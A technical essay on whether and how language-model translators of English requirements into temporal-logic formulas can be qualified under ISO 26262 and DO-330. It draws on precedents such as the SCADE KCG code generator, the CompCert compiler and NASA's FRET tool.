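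Two arguments in Guo's article show how easily a team could convince itself that a tool deserves a better rating. The first is that a malfunctioning code generator deserves medium confidence because its code would very likely not compile. Translators have an equivalent safeguard, since a model checker rejects a formula with a missing bracket. But alarm → (brake W clear) is well formed, so this safeguard misses the errors that matter most. The second argument concerns a tool that trains an image classifier. Guo rates detection at TD3 with 500 test images and at TD1 with "a significantly greater image count", but gives neither a number nor a reason to think that the extra images would include the cases where the classifier fails.

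Neither TI nor TD depends on how often a tool makes errors. This hardly matters for compilers, whose errors are rare, but it matters for translators. Req2Spec, the older tool, mistranslated 29% of Bosch's requirements. At that rate, a project with 400 requirements would start with 116 wrong formulas, and reviewers who catch nine errors out of ten would leave about 12. With a translator that is wrong 2% of the time, the same reviewers would leave about one. Both translators get the same TD and TCL. A team that claims TD1 should therefore estimate how many wrong formulas will remain after review, although the definitions do not require it.

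In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify uses of language models in safety engineering by the model's autonomy, its impact and how observable its output is. Impact resembles tool impact (TI) in ISO 26262, and observability is one part of tool error detection (TD). They also examine over-reliance, which could make a team's measurement of its reviewers outdated.

### Four ways to qualify a tool

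If the translator ends up at TCL2 or TCL3, the team has to qualify it. Clause 11 offers four methods: increased confidence from use, an evaluation of the tool's development process, validation of the tool, and development to a safety standard. The table gives their recommendations as TASKING, a vendor of development tools, lists them, with "++" for highly recommended and "+" for recommended:

| Project | Past use | Development process | Validation | Safety standard |
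|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL A or B, either level | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| ASIL C, tool at TCL2 | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| ASIL C, tool at TCL3 | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| ASIL D, either level | + | + | ++ | ++ |

Ansys gives the same values from the 2018 edition for TCL3. Sources disagree on TCL2. Siemens says the 2018 edition no longer highly recommends development to a safety standard, whereas TASKING still shows "++" at ASIL D. A team that plans to use this method for a TCL2 tool at ASIL D should consult the standard itself.

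Apart from that disputed entry, the recommended methods for TCL2 and TCL3 differ only at ASIL C. Only teams on ASIL C projects therefore have reason to argue at length about whether vehicle tests justify TD2.

It is also unclear whether one method is enough. Ansys reads the four methods as alternatives, and says the team has to choose one that the standard highly recommends. A reader commenting on Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1* quotes the standard as requiring "an appropriate combination of methods" and asks whether an ASIL D project needs both of the highly recommended ones. The article, which describes the 2011 edition, accepts validation alone at every ASIL.

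### The four methods applied to a language model

To claim **increased confidence from use**, the team must show that it has used the tool for the same purpose, with comparable use cases and configuration, that the tool's specification is unchanged, and that it recorded malfunctions systematically. After a model update, that record applies to the old model. The new one could make different mistakes even if the specification still reads "translates English requirements into LTL". Siemens calls it a falsehood when a certificate claims to cover all future versions of a tool, and says that changes require at least a fresh look at the reasons behind the qualification.

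The record may also provide little evidence about the old model. If nobody reviewed the formulas, even many projects without a reported malfunction prove almost nothing, because a weak formula causes no visible failure. A record from projects in which engineers corrected every formula is much better because it includes a count of errors. The team could run those old requirements through the updated model and compare the results with the corrected formulas. That would be useful evidence, but it would count as validation of the new model rather than confidence from use.

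A model that the team runs on its own computers avoids unannounced updates, and the team could freeze it for the length of a project. *GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025) describes a growing need for smaller, locally deployable models because companies may not want to expose their requirements and code to an outside service.

**Evaluation of the tool development process.** An assessor compares the supplier's process with a suitable national or international standard, and needs access to the supplier's internal procedures. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, has had a certification body assess many of its processes and shares the results with customers. A language-model developer could show how it numbers and releases its models, tracks reported faults and tests each new version. However, a general-purpose model may never have had a requirement about temporal logic, so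 evaluating even an exemplary process might not reveal whether the translator omits "always" operators. The engineer who wrote the translator's prompt is also one of its developers, so the engineer's process needs evaluating too.

Siemens objects more generally to process evidence because an audit establishes that a process exists and complies with a standard, but does not guarantee that people followed it.

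**Validation of the software tool** means testing it against its requirements, in the user's own environment and the exact configuration the project uses. It suits a translator best because the tester does not need to know how the model works. The comment that quotes the rule on combining methods also reproduces the validation clause, which has three parts. The evidence must show that the tool meets the requirements of its stated purpose, so that the errors in question either do not occur or will be detected. The team must analyse any malfunction it finds and its possible consequences, and examine how the tool reacts to abnormal conditions.

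Each part is harder for a translator than for a compiler. A compiler's tests can start from the published standard of its programming language, but no such document defines the correct formula for an English sentence. Bagnara expects tens of thousands of tests for a compiler. A translator would need a comparably thorough suite, and it may still mistranslate a sentence that it translated correctly in testing. Abnormal conditions would include an ambiguous requirement, a sentence that refers to a missing table, and a requirement that LTL cannot express. A conventional tool usually stops with an error message, but a language model may return a plausible formula, so the team has to test whether it reports the problem.

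**Development in accordance with a safety standard.** No safety standard fully applies to tool development, so the team selects the relevant requirements from ISO 26262, IEC 61508 or DO-178. This could work for the ordinary program that sends the prompt to the model and extracts the formula. It is much harder to do for the model itself, because under these standards developers work from requirements to design to code, and nobody wrote the model's parameters that way.

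For a TCL3 translator at ASIL C or D, ISO 26262 most strongly recommends two qualification methods. One needs a definition of correctness, and the other does not suit a language model. Teams therefore have good reason to change the process around the translator and aim for TCL1 instead.

### Lowering the level by changing the process

Slotosch and colleagues, most of whom worked at Validas, did this for a real chain of 37 tools that automotive engineers used to develop software close to the hardware. They first modelled the chain's tools, its 136 use cases and the files that pass between them. For each use case with TI2, they listed potential errors, which are abstract descriptions of what could go wrong, such as "file content corrupted", whether or not anyone had seen it happen. As countermeasures, they assigned checks, which detect an error after it has occurred, and restrictions, which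 prevent it, for instance by limiting the tool's permitted inputs. The tools' users reviewed the lists and rejected measures that were not feasible.

Wildmoser and colleagues describe two ways of finding a tool's potential errors. Engineers can ask how each function inside the tool could fail, or they can apply guide words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong" to each part of its output, a technique from the hazard analysis method HAZOP. In their experience, analyzing the tool's functions took considerably more effort and often produced many versions of one error that the same check would catch. For a language model, analyzing the output is also the only practical choice, because nobody can list the model's internal functions.

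Applied to the braking formula, the output-based method might give the following:

| Potential error | Formula returned | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed formula | G(alarm → (brake W clear) | The model checker rejects it |
| Unknown signal | G(alert → (brake W clear)) | A program compares the names with the project's signal list |
| Wrong signal | G(clear → (brake W clear)) | A program tests whether the formula is always true |
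| Missing operator | alarm → (brake W clear) | A reviewer compares it with the English sentence |

The formula with the wrong signal is true of every trace, because *brake W clear* is automatically true whenever *clear* is, so a program can find that error without any knowledge of English. This error is unusually easy to detect. If the translator had confused *alarm* with some other signal on the list, the formula would have passed every automatic check in the table. Finding the missing operator also requires a person or some other source of information about the requirement. The table could include another row for restricting the translator to sentences of a few fixed patterns, but this would remove much of the freedom that made a language model attractive.

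In the engineers' existing process, 11 of the 37 tools were at TCL2 or TCL3. After the team added checks and restrictions, only one tool still needed qualification, at TCL2. Most of the additions, such as having someone inspect a log of the compiler calls, took little extra effort.

The claimed saving comes from a comparison with a ready-made classification from the literature. With that classification, the team rated 25 of the tools within an hour, but 12 of them needed qualification, which at an assumed ten days each makes 120 days of work. The detailed analysis took an average of two days per tool, or 50 days for all 25, and qualifying the one remaining tool brought the total to 60. The ten-day figure is a guess, and the paper acknowledges that qualification can take much longer without a ready-made kit. On the paper's other figures, the analysis saves time once qualifying a tool takes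 more than about four and a half days. The comparison leaves out the continuing work of the added checks, and Validas developed the software for this kind of analysis, so it had an interest in the result. The analysis would plausibly save time for a translator too, because qualifying a language model would surely take longer than ten days.

The weak point is the repeated manual work. Inspecting a log takes minutes, but comparing 400 formulas with 400 requirements takes skilled people and must be repeated whenever the requirements change. Validas itself notes that TCL1 can be more expensive than qualification when detection depends on manual review.

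*AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (Petrovic, 2026) describes a publicly funded German project that adds checks of this kind to a workflow that uses language models to get from requirements to code. The workflow produces intermediate artefacts that engineers can check for consistency, behaviour and traceability to the requirements. Under clause 11, these checks are countermeasures that can improve TD, but each catches only certain errors. For example, a traceability check confirms that every formula is linked to a requirement, but it doesn't detect that a formula is missing its "always" operator.

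IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, gives a team less room to rely on later checks instead of qualifying a tool. It sorts offline tools into three classes by what they produce. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the executable code. T2 tools support testing or verification, so they can miss an error in the code but cannot introduce one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that can contribute to the executable code. A translator that feeds only a model checker would be in T2, and one that feeds a synthesiser would be in T3. According to Slotosch and colleagues, engineers classify each tool in isolation, and a T3 tool must be qualified however many checks follow it. This may change, as a reader's comment on Iskande's article reports that work on the third edition of IEC 61508 aims to make checking a tool's output a more explicit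 alternative to qualifying the tool.

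## What qualified code generators and verification tools had to show

Engineers have already had to qualify translators other than specification translators. *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007), a research report for the FAA, describes compilers, code generators and similar tools as "basically translators" because they all take one artefact as input and produce another.

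Kornecki saw little incentive to qualify such tools, because a team could reach the same outcome with much less effort by verifying their output. Qualification becomes more worthwhile when the output is long and changes often. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023), a vendor's handbook, estimates that verification can take up to 80% of the development budget for high-integrity software, so a code generator whose output nobody has to read can save a lot of money. A translator's formula is usually one line long and much easier to review, so qualifying a translator would probably save less.

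### From 14 objectives to 76

The Forum for Aeronautical Software calls qualification at TQL-5 "a full black box approach", because it requires no evidence of how the tool's developers worked. Holloway and Graydon wrote out the reasoning behind DO-330 as an explicit argument, level by level. Their TQL-5 argument rests on 14 pieces of evidence, which matches the Forum's count:

- Six concern the tool in use. The team establishes why the tool needs qualification, writes its tool operational requirements in enough detail, and shows that they are correct. It then installs the tool correctly, verifies the installed tool against the operational requirements, and confirms that the tool meets the needs of the project.
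- Two concern configuration management. Every item has an unambiguous version, and only authorised releases of the tool go into use.
- Two concern quality assurance. An independent reviewer checks that the team followed its plans, and a separate review checks that the tool conforms to its documents.
- Four concern the authority. The applicant keeps in contact with it, agrees on a method of compliance, submits the evidence, and assesses the tool's known problems.

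Most of what a qualified tool had to show depends on its operational requirements. Airborne software gets its top-level requirements from the system engineers, but a tool has only the requirements its user writes. If those are vague, the tool can pass every test and still be unsuitable.

From TQL-4 upwards, the evidence also covers the tool's development:

| Level | Main evidence added |
|---|---|
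| TQL-4 | Plans, tool requirements derived from the operational requirements, tests that cover all of them, and a system for reporting problems |
| TQL-3 | A software architecture, low-level requirements, and source code traceable to them; tests that execute every statement |
| TQL-2 | Tests that make every decision in the code come out both true and false; independent verification for 16 objectives |
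| TQL-1 | Modified condition/decision coverage; independent verification for 11 more objectives |

The tool requirements at TQL-4 must also define how the tool responds to errors and what instructions its users receive. For a specification translator, they would have to cover how it handles a sentence with two possible readings.

The coverage criteria apply to the tool's own source code. The strictest, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Ansys illustrates it with the decision "A or (B and C)", which has eight possible combinations of inputs and needs four tests. Two tests are enough to make the decision come out both ways, such as one with all three conditions false and one with only A true. But these tests would still pass if a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Modified condition/decision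 coverage adds tests that change B alone and C alone, which expose the mistake.

### SCADE KCG, a code generator for Level A

SCADE Suite lets engineers describe control software as data-flow diagrams and state machines. According to Ansys, Airbus has used it for flight control software and Pratt & Whitney for engine control. Its code generator, KCG, turns these models into C or Ada source code. Ansys develops KCG to TQL-1 so that Level A projects can use the source code without verifying it.

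Scade, the language of the models, has a formal definition. A controller for the braking example could consist of one equation:

brake = not clear and (alarm or previous brake)

In each cycle, the vehicle brakes if the obstacle is still there and either the alarm is on or the vehicle was braking in the previous cycle. This satisfies the faithful formula G(alarm → (brake W clear)), but the first cycle has no previous one, so the engineer has to supply an initial value. SCADE's checks detect a missing initial value or a value that depends on itself within the same cycle, and KCG generates no code from a model that fails them.

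Ansys gives users the qualification plan, the operational requirements with the language manual, the installation procedure, a summary of how KCG complies with DO-330, and two documents that identify the exact tool version and the software environment. The design documents, source code and test cases stay at Ansys, where authorities can audit them. Ansys reports that authorities have audited KCG's qualification documents on a number of past projects, a claim that an applicant's authority could check.

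Meeting such requirements affects how a developer writes the tool. *Using Objective Caml to develop safety-critical embedded tool in a certification framework* describes the decision by Esterel Technologies, then KCG's developer, to write the new generator in OCaml in 2006. It calls the work challenging under DO-178B and similar standards, because quality assurance applies to the tools as much as to the embedded code.

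In return, the user can skip most checks of the generated source code:

| Objective for the source code | What the user still does |
|---|---|
| Complies with the low-level requirements, which are the SCADE model | Reviews the interfaces to operators written outside SCADE |
| Complies with the software architecture | Nothing further |
| Is verifiable | Nothing further |
| Conforms to coding standards | Compares the code's complexity with the limits of a compiler test kit |
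| Is traceable to the low-level requirements | Nothing further |
| Is accurate and consistent | Analyses stack use, execution time and possible overflows on the target computer |

All of this depends on an error-free log from KCG. Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software* also states that users may not modify the generated code.

KCG's qualification extends only to the source code. The team still has to compile that code and test the program on the target computer against the high-level requirements. To test the compiler, Ansys supplies a kit with samples of the kinds of C code that KCG produces. Users compile and run the samples with their own compiler and computer, and compare the complexity of their project's code with that of the samples.

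Qualification also does not cover the steps before the model. If an engineer reads the English requirement and enters "brake = alarm", which fails when the alarm flickers, KCG will produce code that complies with the faulty model. To find the mistake, the team compares the model with the high-level requirements through peer review and simulation. A specification translator automates the step that SCADE users still check by hand, so KCG's success is little evidence that the step could go unchecked.

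Companies can also qualify code generators they develop themselves. Aviation Today's *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool* (2017) reports that Thales qualified one at TQL-2 for a Level B avionics project. The generator produces source code from an XML file. In-house developers have the advantage of access to the design and source code that DO-330 requires at TQL-2.

### CompCert, a compiler with a proof

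CompCert, a C compiler on the market since 2015, comes with a mathematical proof that it compiles correctly. Teams can usually leave a compiler unqualified, but the engine manufacturer MTU qualified CompCert for the control software of diesel engines that drive emergency generators in nuclear power plants (Kästner, Barrho et al., 2018, *CompCert*). The project followed IEC 60880, the standard for such software, so it is not a precedent under DO-330. Airbus staff and researchers have also evaluated CompCert for Level A flight control software (Bedin França, Blazy et al., *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*).

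CompCert compiles a program in 20 passes, through 11 intermediate languages. For each of these languages, and for C and assembly code, CompCert's developers mathematically defined a program's behaviour, which covers whether it stops and which inputs and outputs can be observed. They then proved that the main compilation passes preserve this behaviour and combined the proofs. They used Coq, which helps people construct proofs and then rechecks every step. The proof is about 100,000 lines long and took six person-years.

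The proved property allows the compiled program to do less than the source code permits. C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which parts of an expression are evaluated, and CompCert may pick any permitted option. If the source program S contains no undefined behaviour, then B(C) ⊆ B(S), where B(S) is the set of behaviours that S allows and B(C) is the set of behaviours of the compiled program C. A safety property proved for every behaviour of the source program therefore also holds for the compiled program. The inclusion runs in the same direction in DO-333's condition for a conservative formula.

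Undefined behaviour is an error for which the C standard prescribes no result. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a program that writes to the third element of a two-element array. The write may do no harm, it may overwrite the address at which the program should continue, or an optimising compiler may delete it because nothing uses its result. The proof allows any of these outcomes, so it is of little use for a program with such errors.

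It also leaves out the preprocessor, which prepares the source files, some elements of parsing, and the assembler and linker, which build the final executable. MTU therefore needed other evidence for these parts:

- For the preprocessor, it used a well-established version of GCC and a test suite tailored to the features that its coding rules allow. A tool called RuleChecker reports source code that breaks the rules.
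- For the parts of parsing that the proof leaves out, it ran a publicly available compiler test suite.
- For the assembler and linker, a tool called Valex disassembles the finished program and compares its instructions with CompCert's assembly code. Valex supports only one processor family and two sets of build tools.
- For undefined behaviour, the analyser Astrée examines the source code. It is designed to report every possible runtime error, at the cost of some false alarms.

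MTU also had to qualify Astrée and Valex. It generally asks for a structured development process, good experience in use, and validation for critical tools, and it applied this rule to CompCert too. The compiled software still went through extensive simulator tests, which were required before it could be used on a real engine. CompCert's proof provided very strong evidence for the compilation passes, which are hard to validate by testing. The rest of the qualification looked fairly conventional.

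Switching to CompCert also cut the estimated worst-case processor load by about 28% and stack use by about 40%. MTU had switched off optimisation in the old compiler to reduce risk, but enabled it in CompCert because it trusted the proof. The comparison therefore shows the value of being able to optimise safely, rather than how good CompCert's optimisations are. Kästner works for AbsInt, which sells the compiler, and the figures come from a single application.

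A similar proof for a specification translator would need a mathematical definition of what each English requirement means, and English has none.

### A test suite for a black box

Most qualified tools do a much simpler job than a compiler. A static analyser examines source code without running it, for example to find coding-rule violations. A coverage analyser records which parts of the code the tests have executed. Both can miss a problem but cannot insert one, and they normally need TQL-5.

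LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* describes the support pack that the company supplies with its analysis tools. The pack has separate parts for programming rule checks, structural coverage, data and control coupling, assembly code coverage, and low-level tests, so a project can select the functions it needs. It includes a tool qualification plan, operational requirements, and a verification plan with source code, test cases and expected results. It also includes a template for the accomplishment summary, where the user describes the project's tool chain and records the results.

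The user runs the tests on the project's own installation. One test of a coverage analyser could run a short program with an if-statement on an input that makes the condition true. The test passes only if the analyser reports the "else" branch as unexecuted. A rule checker needs to be tested on code that breaks each rule, because missing a real violation is dangerous, while a false alarm only wastes the engineers' time.

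Other vendors do much the same. MathWorks' *DO Qualification Kit* tells users to adapt the supplied plans, run the supplied tests in their own environment, and keep the results as evidence. HCL Software's *Qualification kit overview* states that its existing DO-178B kit for a code-testing tool also meets TQL-5.

LDRA says the aim is to "prove the absence" of potential errors, which a finite set of tests cannot do. The tests show only that the tool gave the right answers for the examples in the suite. The black-box method relies on the expectation that the tool will also give the right answers for similar code. This is reasonable for a conventional analyser, because the same instructions inside the tool will process that code.

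According to LDRA, a certificate from a testing body such as TÜV has no bearing under DO-330.

Some simple tools need a stricter qualification level than others. Ansys qualifies its SCADE model coverage tool at TQL-4 because users rely on model coverage to skip measuring coverage of the generated code separately. It qualifies a report generator at the less strict TQL-5. The generator only prints SCADE models for human reviewers, but if it left out part of a model, they might approve the rest without noticing. The same reasoning could apply to a program that displays a translator's formulas for review.

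### Living with known defects

A tool can have known defects and still qualify. At every level, DO-330 requires the applicant to examine them and decide whether they undermine the operational requirements. A defect in a function the project never uses, for example, may not matter.

The accomplishment summary for the KCG code generator lists unresolved defects, limitations and conditions of use. A defect entry is useful only if it states what triggers the defect. An invented example might read: "With option X enabled, a state machine inside a loop starts in the wrong state. Disable option X for such models." Engineers can then search their models for this combination and avoid it, or add it to a review checklist.

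MTU worked this way with the compiler it used before CompCert. Kästner and colleagues report that new bugs appeared from time to time, and that MTU had to evaluate each one and, where necessary, change its source code and review checklists. The process became harder once the supplier stopped supporting that version. MTU could then pay the supplier to check whether bugs found in later versions also existed in the old one, or qualify a newer version with a commercial test suite. Both options were expensive, and MTU found neither satisfactory.

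Listing known defects works for conventional tools because engineers can usually recognise the triggers in the input. For a specification translator, the entry "Drops the 'always' operator when a requirement begins with 'When'" would help if the translator did this for every such sentence. If it does so for one sentence but not for another that differs by a single word, engineers can't use the entry to decide which inputs to avoid. The team could instead flag every formula that lacks an outer "always" operator, but then it would be checking the output.

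### What made these tools qualifiable

Four properties made it possible to qualify these tools:

- The input language has a defined meaning. Scade has a reference manual, and C has an international standard as well as the formal definition in CompCert's proof. These definitions settle whether an output is wrong.
- Engineers can compare the output with a reference. The KCG test kit includes a SCADE sample and the C code that should result from it. Users generate the C code again with their own copy of KCG and compare the two versions. For analysis tools, the vendor's expected results serve as the reference.
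- Specialists can inspect the tool's internals. Authorities can audit KCG's source code at Ansys, and Coq can recheck CompCert's proof. Kornecki considered efforts to qualify a development tool "most likely doomed" unless the tool was an in-house one or its supplier disclosed the details of its design. TQL-5 tools do not need this property.
- The version is fixed. DO-330 requires an identified version even at TQL-5, and the test results, the list of defects and any workarounds apply only to that version.

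## Stating what counts as a correct translation

Code generators such as KCG can be qualified partly because their input language has a defined meaning. A specification translator takes in English, which has no formal definition. This makes it harder for the user to write the tool operational requirements, which state what the tool must do and are the starting point for qualification at every level.

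DO-330 calls for these requirements to be "complete, accurate, verifiable, and consistent", but its description of the matching review omits "verifiable". Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1044 Clarification of Objective 4 from DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0* (2020), which answers an industry question about the omission, gives the opinion that the requirements must still be verifiable. Each operational requirement therefore needs a test or an analysis that the tool can pass or fail.

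The requirements also have to describe the right tool. Pothon's guide to the standard, *DO-330/ED-215* (2013), explains that a reviewer checks whether the requirements are complete and relevant for the credit the applicant claims. When the team confirms that the tool meets the project's needs, it also has to consider unwritten ones. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018) adds that the reviewer must confirm that the requirements cover every process the tool eliminates, reduces or automates.

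### A first draft

Suppose a team writes these operational requirements for its translator:

1. The input is one English sentence of at most 60 words, and every signal it names is on the project's signal list.
2. The output is one well-formed LTL formula that uses only signals on the list.
3. If the sentence breaks a limit in item 1, gives a time in seconds or refers to another document, the translator returns a numbered error message and no formula.
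4. If the language model gives no answer, or an answer that is not a formula, the translator returns an error message and no formula.
5. The formula captures the requirement.

Items 1, 3 and 4 set the input limits and error responses that a qualified tool must have. According to *ESBMC*, a verifier's operational requirements must state its intended behaviour and the limits of its coverage. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* includes a list of error messages among the possible contents of a qualification kit.

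Pothon explains that the error messages are meant to prevent the tool from generating wrong outputs. The developers identify the ways the tool can fail and define its response to each. They may also define one general response without naming specific failures, if they add tests showing that the tool handles abnormal input properly. Item 4 is of this general kind, which suits a language model because nobody can list all the ways it might fail. These definitions normally go in the tool requirements, but DO-330 does not require that document at TQL-5, so a team qualifying at that level should put them in the operational requirements.

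Item 3 excludes times in seconds because LTL only orders steps and has no clock. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* tests its translator, Req2LTL, on aerospace requirements, but leaves out those with explicit times and those with no temporal content. A project cannot leave such requirements out, so its translator has to recognise them.

An ordinary program wrapped around the model can enforce the first four items by counting words, searching for times and cross-references, parsing the formula and looking up each signal. *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (Berger et al., 2019) describes a tool of this kind for writing automotive requirements from fixed patterns. It takes its list of variables from a file and checks that every variable in a requirement exists.

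However, a translator that returned G(brake) for every acceptable sentence would pass all the tests for items 1 to 4. Item 5 is the one that matters, but it gives the tester no expected result. To write one, the tester would have to know exactly which behaviours the sentence allows, and the people who wrote the requirement know more than they put in it. In the braking example, they know that a parked lorry might never move, but they left this out of the sentence.

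Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a conference keynote on software assurance, considers the match between a requirement and its specification particularly hard to establish. People are bad at describing their needs in full, and whoever defines the match must understand both the machine and the world it serves. Much of the relevant knowledge is tacit, and clients leave out expectations that they think unimportant or do not know they have.

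To get a testable version of item 5, the team has to replace the authors' intent with something it can write down.

### A reference set agreed by experts

Experts could write the correct formulas for, say, 300 requirements in advance. The translator would pass if each of its formulas were logically equivalent to the experts' formula. A program can decide whether any two LTL formulas are equivalent, even when they look different, like F p and "not G(not p)".

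Req2LTL built such a set for 112 requirements, using a pool of five experts: two aerospace engineers and three formal verification researchers. Two of the five translated each requirement independently. The experts settled differences by discussion, and a senior engineer reviewed the final formulas.

Newcomb and Ochoa used their own formulas only as guides, because a loosely worded requirement can have several correct formalisations. They noted which signals, operators and ordering they expected in each formula, then judged every output by hand. This method is less likely to reject a correct translation, but the verdict depends on the judge. A team could keep some of the flexibility by listing every acceptable formula for each requirement and having a program check outputs against the list.

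Published figures on how often experts disagree about formulas are scarce. The nearest comes from *TLA+-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translating English into another formal language, TLA+. Two people who knew TLA+ independently sorted 50 specifications into three levels of difficulty. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.8, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If they used the three levels about equally often, they agreed on roughly 43 of the 50. This is weak evidence of how often experts would agree that a formula is faithful, because the two were close collaborators choosing among three labels, and experts who each write a formula have far more ways to differ.

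Discussion does not always settle differences either. *Replication in Requirements Engineering* (2023) reports that people who label requirements sometimes insist on their own reading even after seeing the others' reasons. It lists differences in background, language barriers and fatigue among the difficulties, and notes that teams often hold regular meetings to increase agreement. Meetings can produce a single answer, but if the requirement's author is absent, that answer may only reflect who argued best.

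A team can measure its own experts' disagreement with little effort by running the equivalence program on their separate formulas before they talk to each other. The program can also check whether one formula implies the other, in which case one expert read the requirement more strictly. The rate of disagreement on first attempts is worth recording because it indicates how much of the reference set depended on discussion.

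Agreed formulas can still be wrong. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* gives an example from a navigation system with two inertial modules. While both modules are in use, the attitude angle must be a weighted average of their readings, "unless the system switches to single module or GPS signal is restored". The formula that the paper presents as correct has this form:

G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))

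This formula repeats the strong-until error. If GPS never returns and both modules keep working, a system that averages correctly for as long as it runs violates the formula. A translator that returned the better formula, which uses W, would fail a test against this reference.

In a second example from the same paper, the output in a certain mode "will be set to" one of four computations. GPT-4o's translation required one of the four at every step in that mode. The paper counts this as an error because the system may need time to choose. Its formula instead puts F ("eventually") before each computation. But F sets no time limit, so the system could choose an hour later, after leaving the mode, and still satisfy the formula. Another expert might reasonably reject both translations.

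A reference set gives the team a test that anyone can repeat with the same result. The test measures agreement with the experts, so a translation that repeats their errors will pass. It also doesn't check sentences outside the set, which are nearly all the sentences the project will translate. "The formula is equivalent to the reference for these 300 requirements" is verifiable but far from complete. Extending it to "requirements of the same kind" helps only if the team can define the kind. Req2LTL reports that its industrial requirements averaged 43.7 tokens (words or parts of words), against 15.3 in the academic benchmarks, and that 63% of them had at least two layers of nested logic, against 10%. A test on the academic sentences would have included few of the harder ones. A reference set supplies good test cases, but the team still has to get the operational requirements from somewhere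 else.

### A controlled language with fixed meanings

Another solution is to restrict the input. FRET, an open-source NASA tool, accepts only sentences in a restricted form of English that engineers have to learn. Each sentence is built from a fixed series of fields, which *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) lists as scope, condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are required. The scope names the modes of operation in which the requirement applies, and the condition states when it takes effect.

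The sentence "When alarm the vehicle shall immediately satisfy brake" becomes a formula in four steps:

1. A parser splits the sentence into its fields. Here the condition is *alarm*, the component is the vehicle, the timing is "immediately" and the response is *brake*.
2. The kinds of option used in the fields, here no scope, a condition and immediate timing, identify a template key. Each key stands for one pattern with a formal definition.
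3. Fixed rules build the formula for that key, with placeholders C for the condition and R for the response.
4. The program puts the project's signals in place of C and R.

The timing field changes the formula as follows, in somewhat simplified form. The real formulas also specify details such as exactly when a condition takes effect.

| Timing | Formula |
|---|---|
| immediately | G(C → R) |
| eventually | G(C → F R) |
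| always | G(C → G R) |

No step needs judgement, so an ordinary deterministic program can do all four. It always produces the same formula for the same sentence, and it can reject a sentence that does not fit the grammar and return an error message.

The rules themselves still need checking. When FRET's developers added the probability field, they derived and reviewed more than 150 formulas by hand (*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, 2025). They also built a framework to validate that the generated formulas had the intended meaning. This is a lot of work, but a team does it only once for each pattern, and the result applies to every sentence that fits.

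The language model still has to rewrite free English into FRETISH, FRET's restricted English. Similarly, the model in Req2LTL breaks the requirement down into a tree of scopes, relations and basic statements, and fixed rules convert the tree into LTL. With GPT-4o, this method was 88.4% accurate on the industrial requirements, compared with 65.2% when the model wrote the formula directly. The paper guarantees a correct formula only if the tree is faithful to the requirement, and a FRETISH sentence must meet the same condition.

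The model can still make mistakes when it rewrites a requirement. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, one requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else could only listen. The models often kept just half of this rule. A FRETISH sentence with that mistake would still parse, and FRET would correctly translate it into a formula that is missing the other half.

Defaults are another risk. If a requirement omits the timing, FRET uses "eventually", according to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025). The sentence "When alarm the vehicle shall satisfy brake" therefore allows the vehicle to brake ten minutes after the alarm, although most readers would expect it to brake at once. Req2LTL's default is safer in that it protects against a missing "always". If the model finds no scope in a requirement, it puts a G around the whole formula.

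FRET does help people notice such problems. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes its simulator and its explanations in text and diagrams, which show when a requirement applies and what it demands. FRET can also check realisability, meaning whether any component could satisfy the requirements whatever its surroundings do. This check would reject the strong-until braking formula but not a formula that is too weak, because that is easier to satisfy than the faithful one.

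Some requirements do not fit the template. FRET does not support first-order temporal logic, which engineers would need to make a statement about every aircraft in a zone when the number of aircraft has no limit. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes an industrial partner, working on an aircraft engine controller, that wanted to add its own patterns, such as one with timing inside the condition ("if the sensor has sent no data for two seconds"). A translator would have to refuse such requirements, since otherwise the model might force them into a pattern that fits badly.

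The same partner found FRETISH "much more clear" than ordinary English and thought FRET useful because it forces people to think about what a requirement means. This is one partner's opinion, but it counts against handing the rewriting to a model. The benefit came from engineers working to fit requirements into the template, and a team that receives finished FRETISH sentences may not do that work.

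For the deterministic program, the template supplies good operational requirements, such as "For every template key, the formula is equivalent to the key's definition." A tester can check the keys one at a time, so the program could qualify much as a code generator does. For the model's part, the team would have to write "The FRETISH sentence means the same as the English one", which restates item 5. However, the disputed step now produces a sentence that engineers without training in logic can read. Some teams may go further and adopt the FRETISH sentence as the official requirement, keeping the English as a comment. The translation is then correct by definition, and reviewers instead check at the earlier review whether the FRETISH sentence is the right requirement.

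### Translating only clear sentences

The translator could also be required to translate a requirement only when its meaning is clear, and otherwise to refuse or ask. Developers of translators usually aim for something different. *LTLGuard* (2026), which describes a translator built on a small language model, treats the handling of ambiguity as a separate part of correctness, but expects the tool to resolve the ambiguity. This is dangerous when nobody verifies the output, because if the translator silently picks a reading, the people who know the intended meaning never learn that the requirement was ambiguous.

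Item 5 could instead begin: "If the sentence has more than one reading, the translator lists the readings and returns no formula." The engineer's answer to its question then becomes part of the record. Three phrases from the examples above show what the translator could ask:

| Wording | Possible readings | Question |
|---|---|---|
| "brake until the obstacle is cleared" | The obstacle must clear eventually, or it may stay for ever | May the obstacle stay for ever? |
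| "allowed except during EMCON and HERO conditions" | Either condition forbids it, or only both together | Is one condition enough? |
| "the output will be set to" | At once, or at some later time | By when? |

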